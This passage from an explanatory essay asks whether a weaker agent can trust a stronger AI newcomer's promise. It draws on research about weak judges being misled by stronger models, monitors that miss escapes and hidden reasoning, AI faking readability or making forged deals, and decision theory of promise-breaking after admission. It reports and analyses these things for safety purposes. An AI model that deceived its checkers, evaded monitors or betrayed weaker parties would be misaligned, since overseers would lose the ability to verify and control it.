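Zhang and colleagues also had a weaker language model question a stronger one without any prescribed checks. They told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to 198 graduate-level science questions, with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Haiku accepted 6 percent of the wrong answers. It accepted 9 percent when the researchers also told Sonnet that the judge was a smaller model, though that difference could be due to chance.

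An earlier study, *Trust but Verify* (2026), included runs in which Sonnet was not instructed to deceive. Haiku accepted 67 percent of Sonnet's correct first answers and 15 percent of its wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions, Haiku accepted 25 percent of the correct answers and 32 percent of the wrong ones. A weaker agent may therefore do no better than guessing when the arguments are too hard for it to question well.

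Developers can train models to be easier to check. In prover-verifier training, a strong model learns to convince a weaker one, while the weaker one learns to tell sound arguments from misleading ones. Hammond and Adam-Day trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to discuss computer programs with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which had to decide whether each program was correct or contained a subtle bug. In the best set-ups, the verifier was around 11 percent more accurate than one trained alone. But changing the lone verifier's training method also made it much more accurate, so part of that gain may reflect a poor comparison. The researchers warn that their methods do not guarantee safety, and that this training partly teaches a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

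Training a model to be checkable can also make it worse at its job. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, cite an earlier experiment in which a model trained this way solved 60 percent of a set of school maths problems, while a model trained only to be correct solved 80 percent. They avoided the loss by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions for a weaker verifier. The solver was right 57.0 percent of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9 percent, while a single model trained in the older way was right 22.3 percent of the time. If this works for harder tasks, an entrant could explain itself to a weaker agent without becoming a worse defender. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

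In all this work, the verifier tests a definite claim about something fixed, such as a schedule, a program or the answer to a sum. Zhang and colleagues say their guarantees do not cover how a program behaves on every input, and that a revised answer needs a new review. A protection bargain, by contrast, depends on how the entrant behaves as it, the raiders and the other agents all change.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that no known theorem could both be proved about an AI in an unknown environment and establish that the AI is good for everyone. A weaker agent needs less than that, and it might be able to verify that the newcomer's present code never alters the weaker agent's credentials. But the newcomer could still take the network capacity that the weaker agent's jobs need, and the proof would no longer apply once the operator retrained the newcomer.

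### When the stronger agent controls the evidence

A weaker agent's checks can be unreliable because the stronger agent may control the evidence it sees. The LessWrong post *Strategy stealing argument against AI dealmaking* (2025) describes this problem for an AI system dealing with its more powerful developer. Someone at the company suggests promising the AI shares if judges decide, ten years later, that it followed its instructions. A colleague proposes showing the AI forged contracts instead, and training it on fake documents about earlier deals that the company honoured. The AI would behave as it would under a real deal, and the company would keep its shares.

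The argument has four premises: every honest offer has a fake version that the AI cannot tell apart from it, the AI therefore behaves the same under both, the fake always costs less, and a rational developer should choose whatever gets the same behaviour for less. It follows that a rational developer will always choose the fake. An AI that can follow this reasoning will not believe any offer, so even an honest developer cannot make a deal. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, accepts part of this argument in *Making deals with early schemers*, which says that useful deals require, among other things, that the AI has some basic trust that humans are not inventing elaborate lies about them.

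Commenters on the post doubted that fakes would be so easy to make or so convincing. In one test, the word "the" in an instruction was enough to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspect that the scenario was artificial. An AI could also demand evidence that is hard to forge, such as a conversation with an outsider whose writing style it knows. A developer that expects to make many deals also has a reputation to protect, although a record of honouring small deals may be weak evidence that it will honour a large one near the end of the relationship.

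On the computing cluster, the newcomer could stop defending the older agent and record stolen machine time as hardware faults. It would then net 1.5 per period instead of 1, and the older agent would go on paying. But a small risk of discovery would make this unprofitable. Suppose the newcomer has a discount factor of 0.9 and loses the contract if the older agent finds out. Honest defence is worth 10 to it. If c is the chance of discovery in each period, cheating is worth

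1.5/(0.1 + 0.9c),

which is less than 10 when c is above about 5.6 percent. A single sensor that the newcomer does not control might provide that. It would not help against a newcomer that seizes everything at once, because that newcomer has no need to hide.

Digital signatures can make evidence harder to fake. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, consider outside sources that sign each answer with a secret key. A verifier can then accept the answer from an untrusted prover, because the prover cannot change it without invalidating the signature. For example, a neighbouring cluster could sign its reports of raids. The older agent would have to trust the neighbour to report truthfully and protect its key. The newcomer might still hold back reports that made it look bad.

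### Looking inside the model

A weaker agent could also try to observe the entrant's thinking directly. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can examine the numerical activity inside the network. In *Technical primer* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute adds that many monitoring techniques are new and have limits that researchers do not yet know well.

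Outsiders often see less than the developer does. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses ways of governing AI systems while they run, some developers show users only summaries of a model's reasoning. Monitoring a model's internal activity is still at the research stage, and it is not yet known whether written reasoning accurately reflects the model's computation.

Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had anticipated. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out any reasoning, and they are better at leaving out particular content when asked. In simulations, they more often escaped from weakly protected environments without alerting a monitor that saw only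 their actions, although the monitor caught nearly all the most complicated escapes. The researchers told the models to try these things, so the results do not show how often models would do them unprompted. Brodsky (2026) reported in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

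Even perfect access would show only what the entrant is thinking now. The growing entrant in the running example gains by waiting until period 4 to attack, and it doesn't need to think about attacking until then.

### How much checking is enough

The running example requires only a 0.62 chance that the guarantee will hold. As with predictions made from code, whether a passed check establishes that chance depends on how common honest entrants are. If half of all entrants are honest, an honest entrant must be at least 1.6 times as likely to pass the check as a treacherous one. If only one in ten is honest, it must be at least 14.4 times as likely.

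Haiku's judgements of Sonnet's science answers had a ratio of about 4.5. A check that good would be enough if at least 26 percent of entrants were honest. On the harder questions the ratio was below 1, so passing would be no reason for trust. Ten rounds of the map test have a ratio of 1,024, but they prove only that two networks are different.

These figures assume that treacherous entrants, unlike the used-car salesman, do not seek out agents that are bad at checking. The weaker agent can discourage them by making the inspection burdensome for the applicant, for instance by requiring a long period of sealed testing. An entrant nets 5 by seizing everything, so if it has a 10 percent chance of passing, it can expect to gain 0.5 by applying. If the inspection reduced its payoff by 0.6, it would not apply. An honest entrant still would, because it would recover that loss in its first period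 of service.

This works only if the stakes are modest. A superintelligence could gain so much by betraying humans that no inspection would burden it enough to matter. Humans would also need the probability that it will keep its promise to be far higher than 0.62. If betrayal would harm them 1,000 times as much as a kept promise would benefit them, they should accept only if that probability is at least 0.999.

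The weaker agent could also get help from a third agent that is as capable as the entrant. In AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Chen and colleagues point out that debate assumes the two models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. As Guan and colleagues put it, the verifier needs one of the powerful models on its side. The weaker agent then has to decide whether to trust the helper.

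Suppose an adviser can read the entrant perfectly. An honest adviser reports what it finds, and a dishonest one always vouches for the entrant. If half of all entrants are honest, the weaker agent can act on a favourable report as long as the adviser has at least a 37.5 percent chance of being honest. If only one entrant in ten is honest, that chance must be at least 93 percent. In that case, an adviser no more likely to be honest than the entrant would be almost useless. A copy of the entrant would not help at all, since it would be honest only when the entrant was.

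Two independent advisers who are each 75 percent likely to be honest would be enough even then, because a treacherous entrant gets a clean report only if both are dishonest. The weaker agent would have to stop them from coordinating. In one of Hammond and Adam-Day's set-ups, two provers can agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate during questioning, so the verifier can compare their answers.

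Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two superintelligences could overcome their distrust of each other by jointly building a third and gradually handing power to it. Both would have to understand the third system well enough to trust it. A much weaker agent could watch the construction without being able to tell whether its partner had left itself a way to take control later.

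## Would a rational agent keep the promise after it has been let in?

If a weaker agent cannot inspect the entrant forever, it has to predict what the entrant will do later. If the entrant is rational, the prediction depends on whether a rational agent keeps a promise after getting what it wanted. Philosophers have argued about a very similar case since the 1980s.

### A lift across the desert

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a motorist whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The motorist promises the only other driver, a stranger, a large reward on arrival for a lift home. The motorist cannot lie convincingly and never knowingly does anything that is worse for themselves. Once home, they would be better off not paying. Both drivers know this, so the stranger drives on. The motorist cannot solve the problem by deciding to keep the promise, because nobody can decide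 to do what they know they will not do.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives figures for a version of this story. The passenger is dying, and survival is worth $1,000,000 to them. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city and can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy. A passenger who would pay gets the lift 99 percent of the time and gains $989,010 on average, compared with $10,000 for one who would not pay.

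In a protection bargain, the weaker agent is like a driver who gives someone a ride in return for a promise to pay later. It has to act first and cannot enforce the promise afterwards. The newcomer is like the passenger, and keeps its promise by behaving well in every later period. The weaker agent takes a greater risk than the driver, who loses only a fare if the passenger cheats.

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action that will have the best effects. A passenger in the city has already had the lift, so paying has no further benefit, and a causal decision theorist keeps the money. The growing entrant in the earlier example is in the same position in period 4. It has already been let in, and attacking is now worth 7.81 while keeping its promise is worth 6.67, so it attacks.

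Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. A passenger who follows this theory would also refuse to pay, because they already know they are in the city, and learning that they had paid would only mean learning that they were $1,000 poorer.

Yet both kinds of agent would choose to bind themselves beforehand. A causal decision theorist in the desert who could change their own character would become someone who pays, because this would cause the driver to stop. An AI entrant that can rewrite itself might do the same before it applies for admission. The weaker agent would then need to know whether the entrant could change back.

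### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that keeping such a promise is rational. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for it at the time, so others exclude it from agreements once they recognise this. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements with others who are likely to keep them too, even when it could gain by cheating. It does better overall because it gets more opportunities to cooperate. Gauthier concluded that a disposition is rational if having it makes one's life go better, and an act is rational if it comes from such a disposition.

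Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, objected that a useful disposition can lead to irrational acts. Suppose a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but while its effects last he also burns manuscripts he wants to preserve. On Gauthier's view, burning them is rational too, which Parfit found very hard to believe.

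Gauthier's argument no longer covers every promise if a disposition has to be useful at the time the agent acts on it. Trustworthiness is useful while an agent negotiates, but not when it has to keep a promise that it could break quickly and secretly. An entrant negotiates its admission only once, so unless it is seeking other partners who would hear about a betrayal, it would do best to be trustworthy during the negotiation and lose the disposition afterwards.

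Gauthier also assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can partly see their intentions. He later gave up the claim that people cannot deceive others, but Parfit thought the argument needed it. A weaker agent may be able to partly see a newcomer's intentions when it arrives, but lose that ability as the newcomer grows.

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) starts from the aim that one's life should go as well as possible. On the resulting view, as MacIntosh (2022) summarises it, a rational agent will not carry out an intention if it expects that doing so would make its life go worse than if it had never formed the intention. An entrant's promise can therefore lapse when better opportunities appear.

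Suppose that from period 4 the entrant could earn 2 per period by guarding a larger cluster, but its promise prevents it from leaving. With a discount factor of 0.85, keeping the promise is worth 6.67 from the start. If it had never made the promise, it would have earned nothing for four periods and 2 per period after that, worth 6.96. It may therefore stop defending the weaker agent. But if restraint counts as a separate promise, the entrant must still leave without seizing anything. Its first four fees and its new income are worth about 10.1 together, so leaving peacefully makes it better off than if it had never come.

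Parfit and Gauthier disagreed about whether keeping a costly promise is rational. The weaker agent only needs to know whether the newcomer will keep its promise of protection. If the newcomer is trustworthy and cannot stop being so, it will keep that promise even if Parfit is right that doing so is irrational.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares reached a conclusion similar to Gauthier's through different reasoning. In functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats its decision as the output of a procedure that may also be running elsewhere. Two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a driver who can predict the passenger has a model of the passenger's decision procedure.

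A passenger who follows functional decision theory (FDT) asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best result. If the output is "don't pay", the driver predicts this and probably leaves the passenger to die, while "pay" probably saves the passenger at a cost of $1,000. The passenger therefore pays, even after it has reached the city. The driver does not have to know the passenger's code to make this prediction. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) likens modelling another agent's decisions to judging it by its reputation.

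A causal decision theorist will object that the passenger in the city is giving away $1,000 for nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents who reason that way rarely reach the city, and that causal decision theorists would choose in advance to become agents who pay. Causal decision theorists usually answer that some situations reward irrational agents without making them rational. Yudkowsky and Soares think this answer fails here, because the driver rewards passengers for what they will do, however they reach that decision.

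Proponents of functional decision theory (FDT) acknowledge that its main drawback is technical. An FDT agent has to imagine its procedure giving a different output from the same input, which is like imagining that a correct sum had a different answer. Nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this. This matters in a protection bargain because the entrant has to judge how far its admission depended on what it would do later. If the weaker agent made only a rough guess about what the entrant would do, FDT does not yet give a clear answer on whether the entrant should keep its promise.

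### When it pays to be a promise-keeper

The benefit of being trustworthy depends on how well the weaker agent can recognise it. Suppose the weaker agent judges each entrant correctly with probability r and admits those it takes to be promise-keepers. A keeper gains K if it gets in, a breaker gains V, and neither gains anything otherwise. Being a keeper pays when

rK ≥ (1 − r)V,

or equivalently when

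r ≥ V/(K + V).

For the growing entrant, keeping the promise is worth K = 6.67. Collecting four fees and then attacking is worth V = 7.27, valued as of the first day. The weaker agent therefore has to be right only 52 percent of the time. But if breaking the promise were worth 100 times as much as keeping it, as it might be for a superintelligence, the weaker agent would have to be right 99 percent of the time.

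A weaker agent whose judgement is 52 percent accurate should rely on it only if at least a quarter of all entrants are keepers. This threshold is lower than in the original example because the breaker here defends the weaker agent for four periods before attacking.

The formula also assumes that the weaker agent is equally good at recognising keepers and breakers. If it admits 95 percent of keepers and 90 percent of breakers, it is right 52.5 percent of the time when half of all entrants are keepers. But a keeper can expect 6.34 and a breaker 6.54, so breaking the promise is the better choice. For keeping the promise to be rational, keepers must be at least V/K times as likely to get in as breakers. A strict agent that admits 10 percent of keepers and 5 percent of breakers gives entrants a much stronger reason to be trustworthy, although it turns away most keepers.

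A human can rarely choose their own character, and an AI system may have no say in its training, but the system's developer can calculate whether it pays to build one that keeps its promises. A company that wants other agents to admit its system has a reason to build that kind if those agents can tell whether a system will keep its promise. If they can't, the company will earn more from a system that breaks it.

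### Humans who can only guess

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares (2022) considers humans deciding whether to release a superintelligent AI that wants only paperclips. Some people hope that an AI following functional decision theory (FDT) or a similar theory would be generally cooperative, and so would leave humanity a few stars. Soares answers that such agents cooperate only when doing so gets them more of what they want. For example, if someone puts money in two boxes without trying to predict what an FDT agent will do, the agent takes both.

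Suppose the AI promises humans half the universe in return for its release. Breaking the promise would give it twice as much as keeping it, so by the formula above, humans would have to judge it correctly at least two thirds of the time for honesty to serve it at least as well as treachery. Soares expects them to look at a mind they do not understand, give it a 50 percent chance of keeping its word, and release it because a quarter of the universe on average seems better than the alternatives. They would release a treacherous AI that looked the same to them for the same reason, so the AI would lose nothing by being treacherous.

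Soares accepts that the AI would have a reason to make its mind readable if this were the only way to get out, but thinks it would have an even stronger reason to fake readability. It could hide part of its decision-making where humans would miss it but a more capable reader would find it, then cooperate with that reader and betray the humans.

Even humans who could read the AI would still have to specify what they wanted in terms that the AI's concepts captured exactly. Another AI might also offer the first one better terms than the humans do. In an example from a commenter on the post, an AI that wants paperclips makes a deal with the next AI in line, which wants staples. The first AI refuses to give humans half the universe, so they release the second, which makes three quarters of the universe into paperclips.

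Soares adds that people able to verify such a bargain could more easily build an AI that helped them unconditionally. This is a strong objection to releasing a dangerous AI in the hope of trading with it. It has less force for the older agent on the computing cluster, because that agent cannot build a defender and is choosing among newcomers that other companies have built.

The most detailed reply to Soares is the top comment on the post. The commenter accepts that decision theory will not get humans a large share of the universe, but argues that a misaligned AI is somewhat likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living humans want.

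The less the AI gives up by keeping its promise, the less enforcement the promise needs. If it must give up half of what it could have, keeping the promise is in its interest only if humans are at most half as likely to release an AI that would break the promise as one that would keep it. If it must give up only a millionth, a difference of one part in a million in the likelihood of release is enough.

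Soares replies that an AI could be sure that even this small difference did not exist. To keep a single star system for itself, it would need evidence as strong as about 75 coin tosses all landing heads, or odds of about 38 billion trillion to one. Soares thinks a superintelligence could become that confident by studying how the humans had examined it and seeing that they never looked in the right place. For a concession of one millionth, about 20 coin tosses would be enough, so his argument is weakest against the smallest concessions. Soares also accepts that an AI might give up a star system more readily if the last one did little to advance its goal.

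Even a concession of this size might not fulfill the guarantee. According to the comment, an AI willing to devote a few resources to humans could still kill huge numbers of them in a conflict or while racing against other AIs.

### The fear of someone stronger

According to an argument that has circulated on internet forums, the entrant has a reason for restraint that does not depend on the weaker agent's judgement. However strong the entrant is, it may one day meet something stronger, which might treat the entrant as the entrant treated weaker agents.

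Imagine a chain of civilisations, each of which meets a weaker one and is later discovered by a stronger one. If the stronger civilisation in a meeting is generous, both get 2 points. If it is selfish, it gets 3 and the weaker one gets nothing. Over its two meetings, each civilisation gets 3 points if everyone is selfish (3 + 0) and 4 if everyone is generous (2 + 2).

Generosity can be stable if each civilisation treats a weaker one as well as that one treated its own weaker neighbour. A civilisation that takes the extra 1 will then lose 2 if it meets a stronger civilisation that follows this rule. If the chance of such a meeting is q, generosity is worthwhile when 2q is at least 1, so q must be at least one half.

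Suppose a stronger agent would take everything from an entrant that broke its promise but leave it alone if it had kept it. The growing entrant should keep its promise if it thinks the chance of meeting such an agent is at least 8 percent. The required chance rises with how much the entrant could gain by breaking its promise. If breaking it were worth 100 times as much as keeping it, the chance would have to be at least 99 percent.

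Universal selfishness is also stable. If everyone above a civilisation will exploit it whatever it does, it gains nothing by being kind to those below. Generosity can also break down from the top of the chain. An agent certain that nothing stronger exists has no reason for restraint. The agent just below can foresee this, so it has no reason for restraint either, and so on down the chain.

Supporters answer that no agent could be certain of being the strongest. The universe is almost 14 billion years old, and an AI built by another civilisation may have had a long head start. They add that leaving humans a small protected territory would use very little of a powerful AI's resources. But this possibility deters betrayal only if a stronger agent would find out how the newcomer treated the weak and care about it. Soares doubts that the universe is full of minds that would punish such betrayals,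 or that they could offer an AI enough to make up for losing half the universe.

The argument is more convincing for a newcomer on a computing cluster, because it can expect more capable systems to arrive within months, and those systems may be able to read the logs. They would still need some reason to punish the newcomer for breaking its promise.

One simulation of the idea used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent's points were also its power. Agents could die, and those that attacked non-aggressors got a reputation for it. With the default settings, many cooperative strategies usually survived and nearly all the aggressive ones died out. But very occasionally, the only survivor was a strategy that reciprocated with stronger agents and exploited weaker ones. Such a newcomer would be especially dangerous to a weaker agent, because agents stronger than the newcomer could truthfully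 report that it had always cooperated with them. The simulation also assumed that reputations form, which is one of the claims in the argument that need support.

### Cooperation between similar agents

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a form of reasoning, called superrationality, that would not need a record of past behaviour. A superrational agent assumes that others who reason as it does will reach the same conclusion, so it chooses the one it would like them all to reach. An entrant might spare the weaker agent because its own decision is evidence that a stronger agent would spare the entrant. In the chain of civilisations, being generous lowers a civilisation's payoff by 1, and being spared later raises it by 2. If a stronger civilisation is certain to arrive, generosity is rational only if the decision to be generous raises the civilisation's estimate of its chance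 of being spared by at least 50 percentage points.

Some AI systems seem to reason this way. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that agents based on large AI models consistently settled into cooperation in simple social dilemmas where standard game theory predicts defection. They attribute this to the agents predicting their own actions along with their surroundings. If another agent seems to behave similarly, an agent's own decision to cooperate is evidence that the other will cooperate too. An earlier paper, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), applied this idea to two identical copies of an AI playing a Prisoner's Dilemma.

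In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) measured how similar two players must be for a language model to cooperate. They had nine models play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player got 2 if both cooperated, 1 if both defected, and 3 for defecting while the other cooperated. They told each model what percentage of its decision-making it shared with the other player.

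Suppose both players intend to cooperate, and b is the chance that if one switches to defection, the other does too. Switching is then worth b + 3(1 − b), or 3 − 2b. When b is at least one half, this is no more than the 2 from cooperating. Six of the models roughly followed this pattern. They always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent, and most of the change had happened by 60 to 80 percent. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at 80 percent similarity, but never at 100 percent.

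These results may not carry over to agents of very different ability. When the researchers calculated similarity from five models' answers to Humanity's Last Exam, the scores were low and the models almost always defected. Their average payoff was 1.016, just above the payoff for mutual defection. It rose to 1.728 when the similarity scores were based on moral questions. A large gap in knowledge might therefore prevent cooperation, or it might not matter if the two agents still made similar moral choices. The experiment did not pair a weak agent with a vastly stronger one.

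There is no agreed rule for how similar two agents have to be for their choices to count as linked. A commenter on Soares's post suspects that one rational agent might see its choices as linked to those of anything that reasons roughly as it does, while another might see a link only with near-exact copies of itself. A superintelligence of the second kind would see no link between its decision and a human's.

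A separate problem is that the entrant acts after the weaker agent has admitted it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's own choice can be evidence about a choice it has not yet seen. The entrant already knows it has been admitted, so keeping or breaking its promise gives it no further evidence about the weaker agent's choice. An evidential decision theorist therefore breaks the promise, just as it refuses to pay the driver. Kundu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Anthropic in which more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably. Such models might cooperate readily with their equals and still betray a weaker agent that had let them in.

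Similarity can also mislead the weaker agent. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in response to high similarity scores even when the scores supposedly compared random coin tosses. When models judged similarity for themselves from another model's answers and reasoning, they usually rated it high, even on Humanity's Last Exam. A treacherous newcomer might therefore get in by explaining itself as the weaker agent would.

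## What outside arrangements could hold the stronger agent to its word?

A weaker agent that cannot predict what an entrant will want later can ask the entrant to arrange, before admission, to lose something if it breaks its promise. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) argued that a negotiator can gain an advantage through "the power to bind oneself". He imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. If the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, a seller who knows about the bet cannot get more than $16,000.

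A promise is easier to trust when the other side can punish the promiser for breaking it. Textbooks list a "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. Schelling explained that companies want this right because few people would lend to a company that no court could force to repay. Where there are no courts, people need another way to make their promises credible. For example, a kidnapper might like to free a prisoner but not trust him to keep quiet. The prisoner could do something in front of the kidnapper that the kidnapper could later use to blackmail him. Similarly, the newcomer on the computing cluster could give the older agent a key that shuts down some of the newcomer's own systems, which the older agent could use if the newcomer broke its word.

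Schelling's reasoning also applies to the promise of defence. A state that stations a few troops where they could not escape an attack will find it harder to stay out of the fighting. He suggested that a strong state may sign a defence treaty with a weak one to give up "an embarrassing freedom of choice". Similarly, the newcomer could run its own essential jobs on the older agent's machines, so that raiders would harm both.

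He also recommended dividing large exchanges into small ones. If two people each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other pays too, they can contribute a little at a time, so that neither risks more than one instalment. The newcomer could likewise gain permissions in stages, but this would restrain it only while it still needs the next one.

### Hostages in trade

The economist Williamson studied how firms support trade with the equivalent of hostages, meaning anything that one side values and will lose if it backs out (*Credible Commitments*, 1983). He later modeled a producer who invests in special equipment for a buyer who may cancel the order (*The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, 1985).

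Suppose the equipment costs 10 and filling the order costs another 30. The buyer will find out later what the goods are worth to it, and every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If the buyer pays only for filled orders, the producer has to charge 50 to break even. The buyer then cancels half the time, including when the goods are worth between 30 and 50, which is more than they would cost to finish.

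Now suppose the buyer posts a hostage worth 10, which the producer keeps if the buyer cancels. The price falls to 40, and the buyer cancels only when the goods are worth less than 30. Its average gain rises from 12.5 to 14.5, so the buyer profits from binding itself.

This works because the hostage compensates the producer. If the producer had no use for it, the buyer would be better off offering none. But a hostage that the holder values can also tempt the holder to cheat, as the economist David Friedman explains in *The Hostage Problem*. A seller who holds a cash deposit may be tempted to keep it and sell the goods to someone else. A hostage such as the buyer's eldest son gives the seller no reason to cheat, because he is precious to the buyer but useless to the seller.

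In the running example, the weaker agent would have little reason to seize a small hostage dishonestly, because with a discount factor of 0.85, a lasting guarantee is worth 16.7 more to it than standing alone. The hostage could therefore be something useful to the weaker agent, which would give it some compensation if the entrant betrayed it.

### A bond for the growing entrant

A bond is something of value that the entrant places out of its own reach and loses if it breaks the guarantee. The growing entrant values keeping its promise at 6.67, while an attack eventually comes to be worth almost 8. If breaking the promise also costs it a bond of 1.33, an attack is never worth more than

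8 − 1.33 = 6.67.

The entrant therefore never gains by breaking its promise. The weaker agent can admit it for the original fee of 1.5 and expect a payoff of 56.7 instead of the 40 it gets by refusing.

The bond must be worth something to the entrant even while the entrant cannot reach it. An asset that is locked away forever and yields nothing is already lost, so threatening to take it has no effect. With a discount factor of 0.85, an asset that pays the entrant 0.2 per period is worth 1.33. The weaker agent could get the same promise by raising the fee it pays the entrant by 0.2, but with a bond the incentive comes from the entrant's own property. The holder also cannot return the asset on a fixed date, because a fully grown entrant would attack as soon as it got the asset back.

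If the entrant has an even chance of recovering the bond when it attacks, the bond has to be twice as large, or 2.67. If the entrant is certain to recover the bond, no amount is large enough. The entrant may also care much less about the money once it is much richer than it was on arrival, and a bond that has lost three quarters of its value to the entrant deters only a quarter as much.

The gain from breaking the promise may also be larger than expected. If the entrant could take a further 3.5 in every period after an attack, breaking the promise would be worth about 27.8, so the bond would have to be about 21.2. By Powell's condition, no schedule of payments from the two agents' joint income could then sustain the bargain. A bond still could, because the entrant can pledge property from elsewhere. But the entrant would need property worth more than three times what it expects to earn from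 the bargain.

Friedman illustrates these failures with two old stories. In Norse myth, the gods ask to tie up the wolf Fenrir and promise to free him if he cannot break the fetter. He agrees only if the god Tyr puts a hand in his mouth. Fenrir has underestimated how badly the gods want him tied up, so they leave him bound and Tyr loses the hand. In twelfth-century England, the baron John Marshal gave King Stephen his son William as security for a promise to surrender a castle if no help arrived within three days. John used the time to prepare for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he still had the hammer and anvil to make more sons.

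Stephen did not carry out his threat. A reader's note on Williamson's article makes the same objection in general terms, that a hostage deters cheating only if the holder would find it rational to carry out the forfeit once the cheating has happened. A bond that transfers automatically avoids this problem, but somebody still has to define what triggers the transfer. Schelling advised attaching penalties to visible acts, such as carrying weapons rather than using them, and dividing the penalties into small steps. On the cluster, the newcomer might lose a twentieth of its bond each time it opened a file of credentials without permission. A minor offence would then leave most of the bond in place, which matters because a newcomer that has lost everything has no further reason to behave.

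The entrant could also try to corrupt whoever holds the bond. In Schelling's house example, the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Schelling noted that betting with many people would make this much harder. If an entrant had a 20 percent chance of corrupting any one holder, and three independent holders all had to agree to a release, its chance of corrupting all three would be 0.8 percent.

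### Reassuring rivals

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a case with much higher stakes. The stronger party is the United States, which might develop AI that gives it a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way against every rival indefinitely. Its rivals, the weaker parties, cannot stop it from growing by refusing to admit it, but they can attack before the AI is ready. The United States would promise only restraint, in that it would not threaten their survival. Patell and Guest say that such an advantage may be technically impossible, but that fear of it could be enough to start a war.

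The paper identifies two obstacles to a believable promise. The "power shift problem" is that penalties that look heavy today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The "type shift problem" is that a country's intentions may change, either because new leaders take over or because power changes the current ones.

In their model, the stronger state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a costly signal of restraint, and the weaker state then decides whether to attack. If the weaker state doesn't attack, the stronger state gains its advantage and decides whether to use it. Suppose a war would reduce each side's payoff by 10, and using the advantage would add 50 to an aggressive state's payoff and nothing to a restrained one's.

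A state ties its hands when it accepts a penalty that it will suffer only if it breaks its promise. A penalty of at least 50 would stop even an aggressive state from using its advantage, so the weaker state could safely hold back. Aggressive and non-aggressive states would both accept the penalty to avoid a war, so the weaker state could not infer their intentions from their acceptance. An aggressive state would refuse, and so reveal its intentions, only if it preferred an early war to having an advantage it could not use.

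Patell and Guest doubt that the usual penalty for breaking a public promise, a damaged reputation, would be enough to hold the United States to its word. American voters might not punish a leader who broke a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Other governments could punish the country only if it still needed something from them.

Sunk costs, which a state pays up front whatever it does later, work even less well. A restrained state would pay up to 10 to avoid a war. An aggressive state would pay up to 60, because peace also gives it the chance to use its advantage. The aggressive state would therefore copy any signal the restrained one would be willing to send. Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base, have the same weakness, because the state pays them whether or not it keeps its promise.

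The same problem arises with the growing entrant. One that intends to keep its promise values admission at 6.67, and one that intends to attack in period 4 values it at 7.27, so an entrance fee high enough to deter the attacker would also deter the honest entrant. This is true only when treachery is worth more to the entrant than honesty. In the earlier example where the entrant's strength never changed, an entrant with a discount factor of 0.9 valued honest service at 10, while an impatient one gained 5 by attacking at once. A fee of 6 would deter only the impatient one. Sunk costs can therefore be used to identify patient entrants, but not to tell which of the entrants about to become very powerful are honest.

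Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising. A state pays these in advance and recovers some of them later, depending on what it does. In the standard example, a government that builds bomb shelters shows that it is ready to fight, since the shelters will reduce its losses in a war. To show restraint, the United States could instead place assets in escrow with an independent holder, as a bond that it would recover by behaving well. In the model, losing the bond would have to cost the United States at least 50.

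Real escrow would have the same problems as the small bond, on a larger scale. If the holder returned the assets on a set date, the United States could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest suggest keeping a large number of AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. The United States could keep using the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. An aggressive United States might capture the chips, but it would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time. Historical artefacts are one suggestion for assets that would stay scarce however rich AI makes a country.

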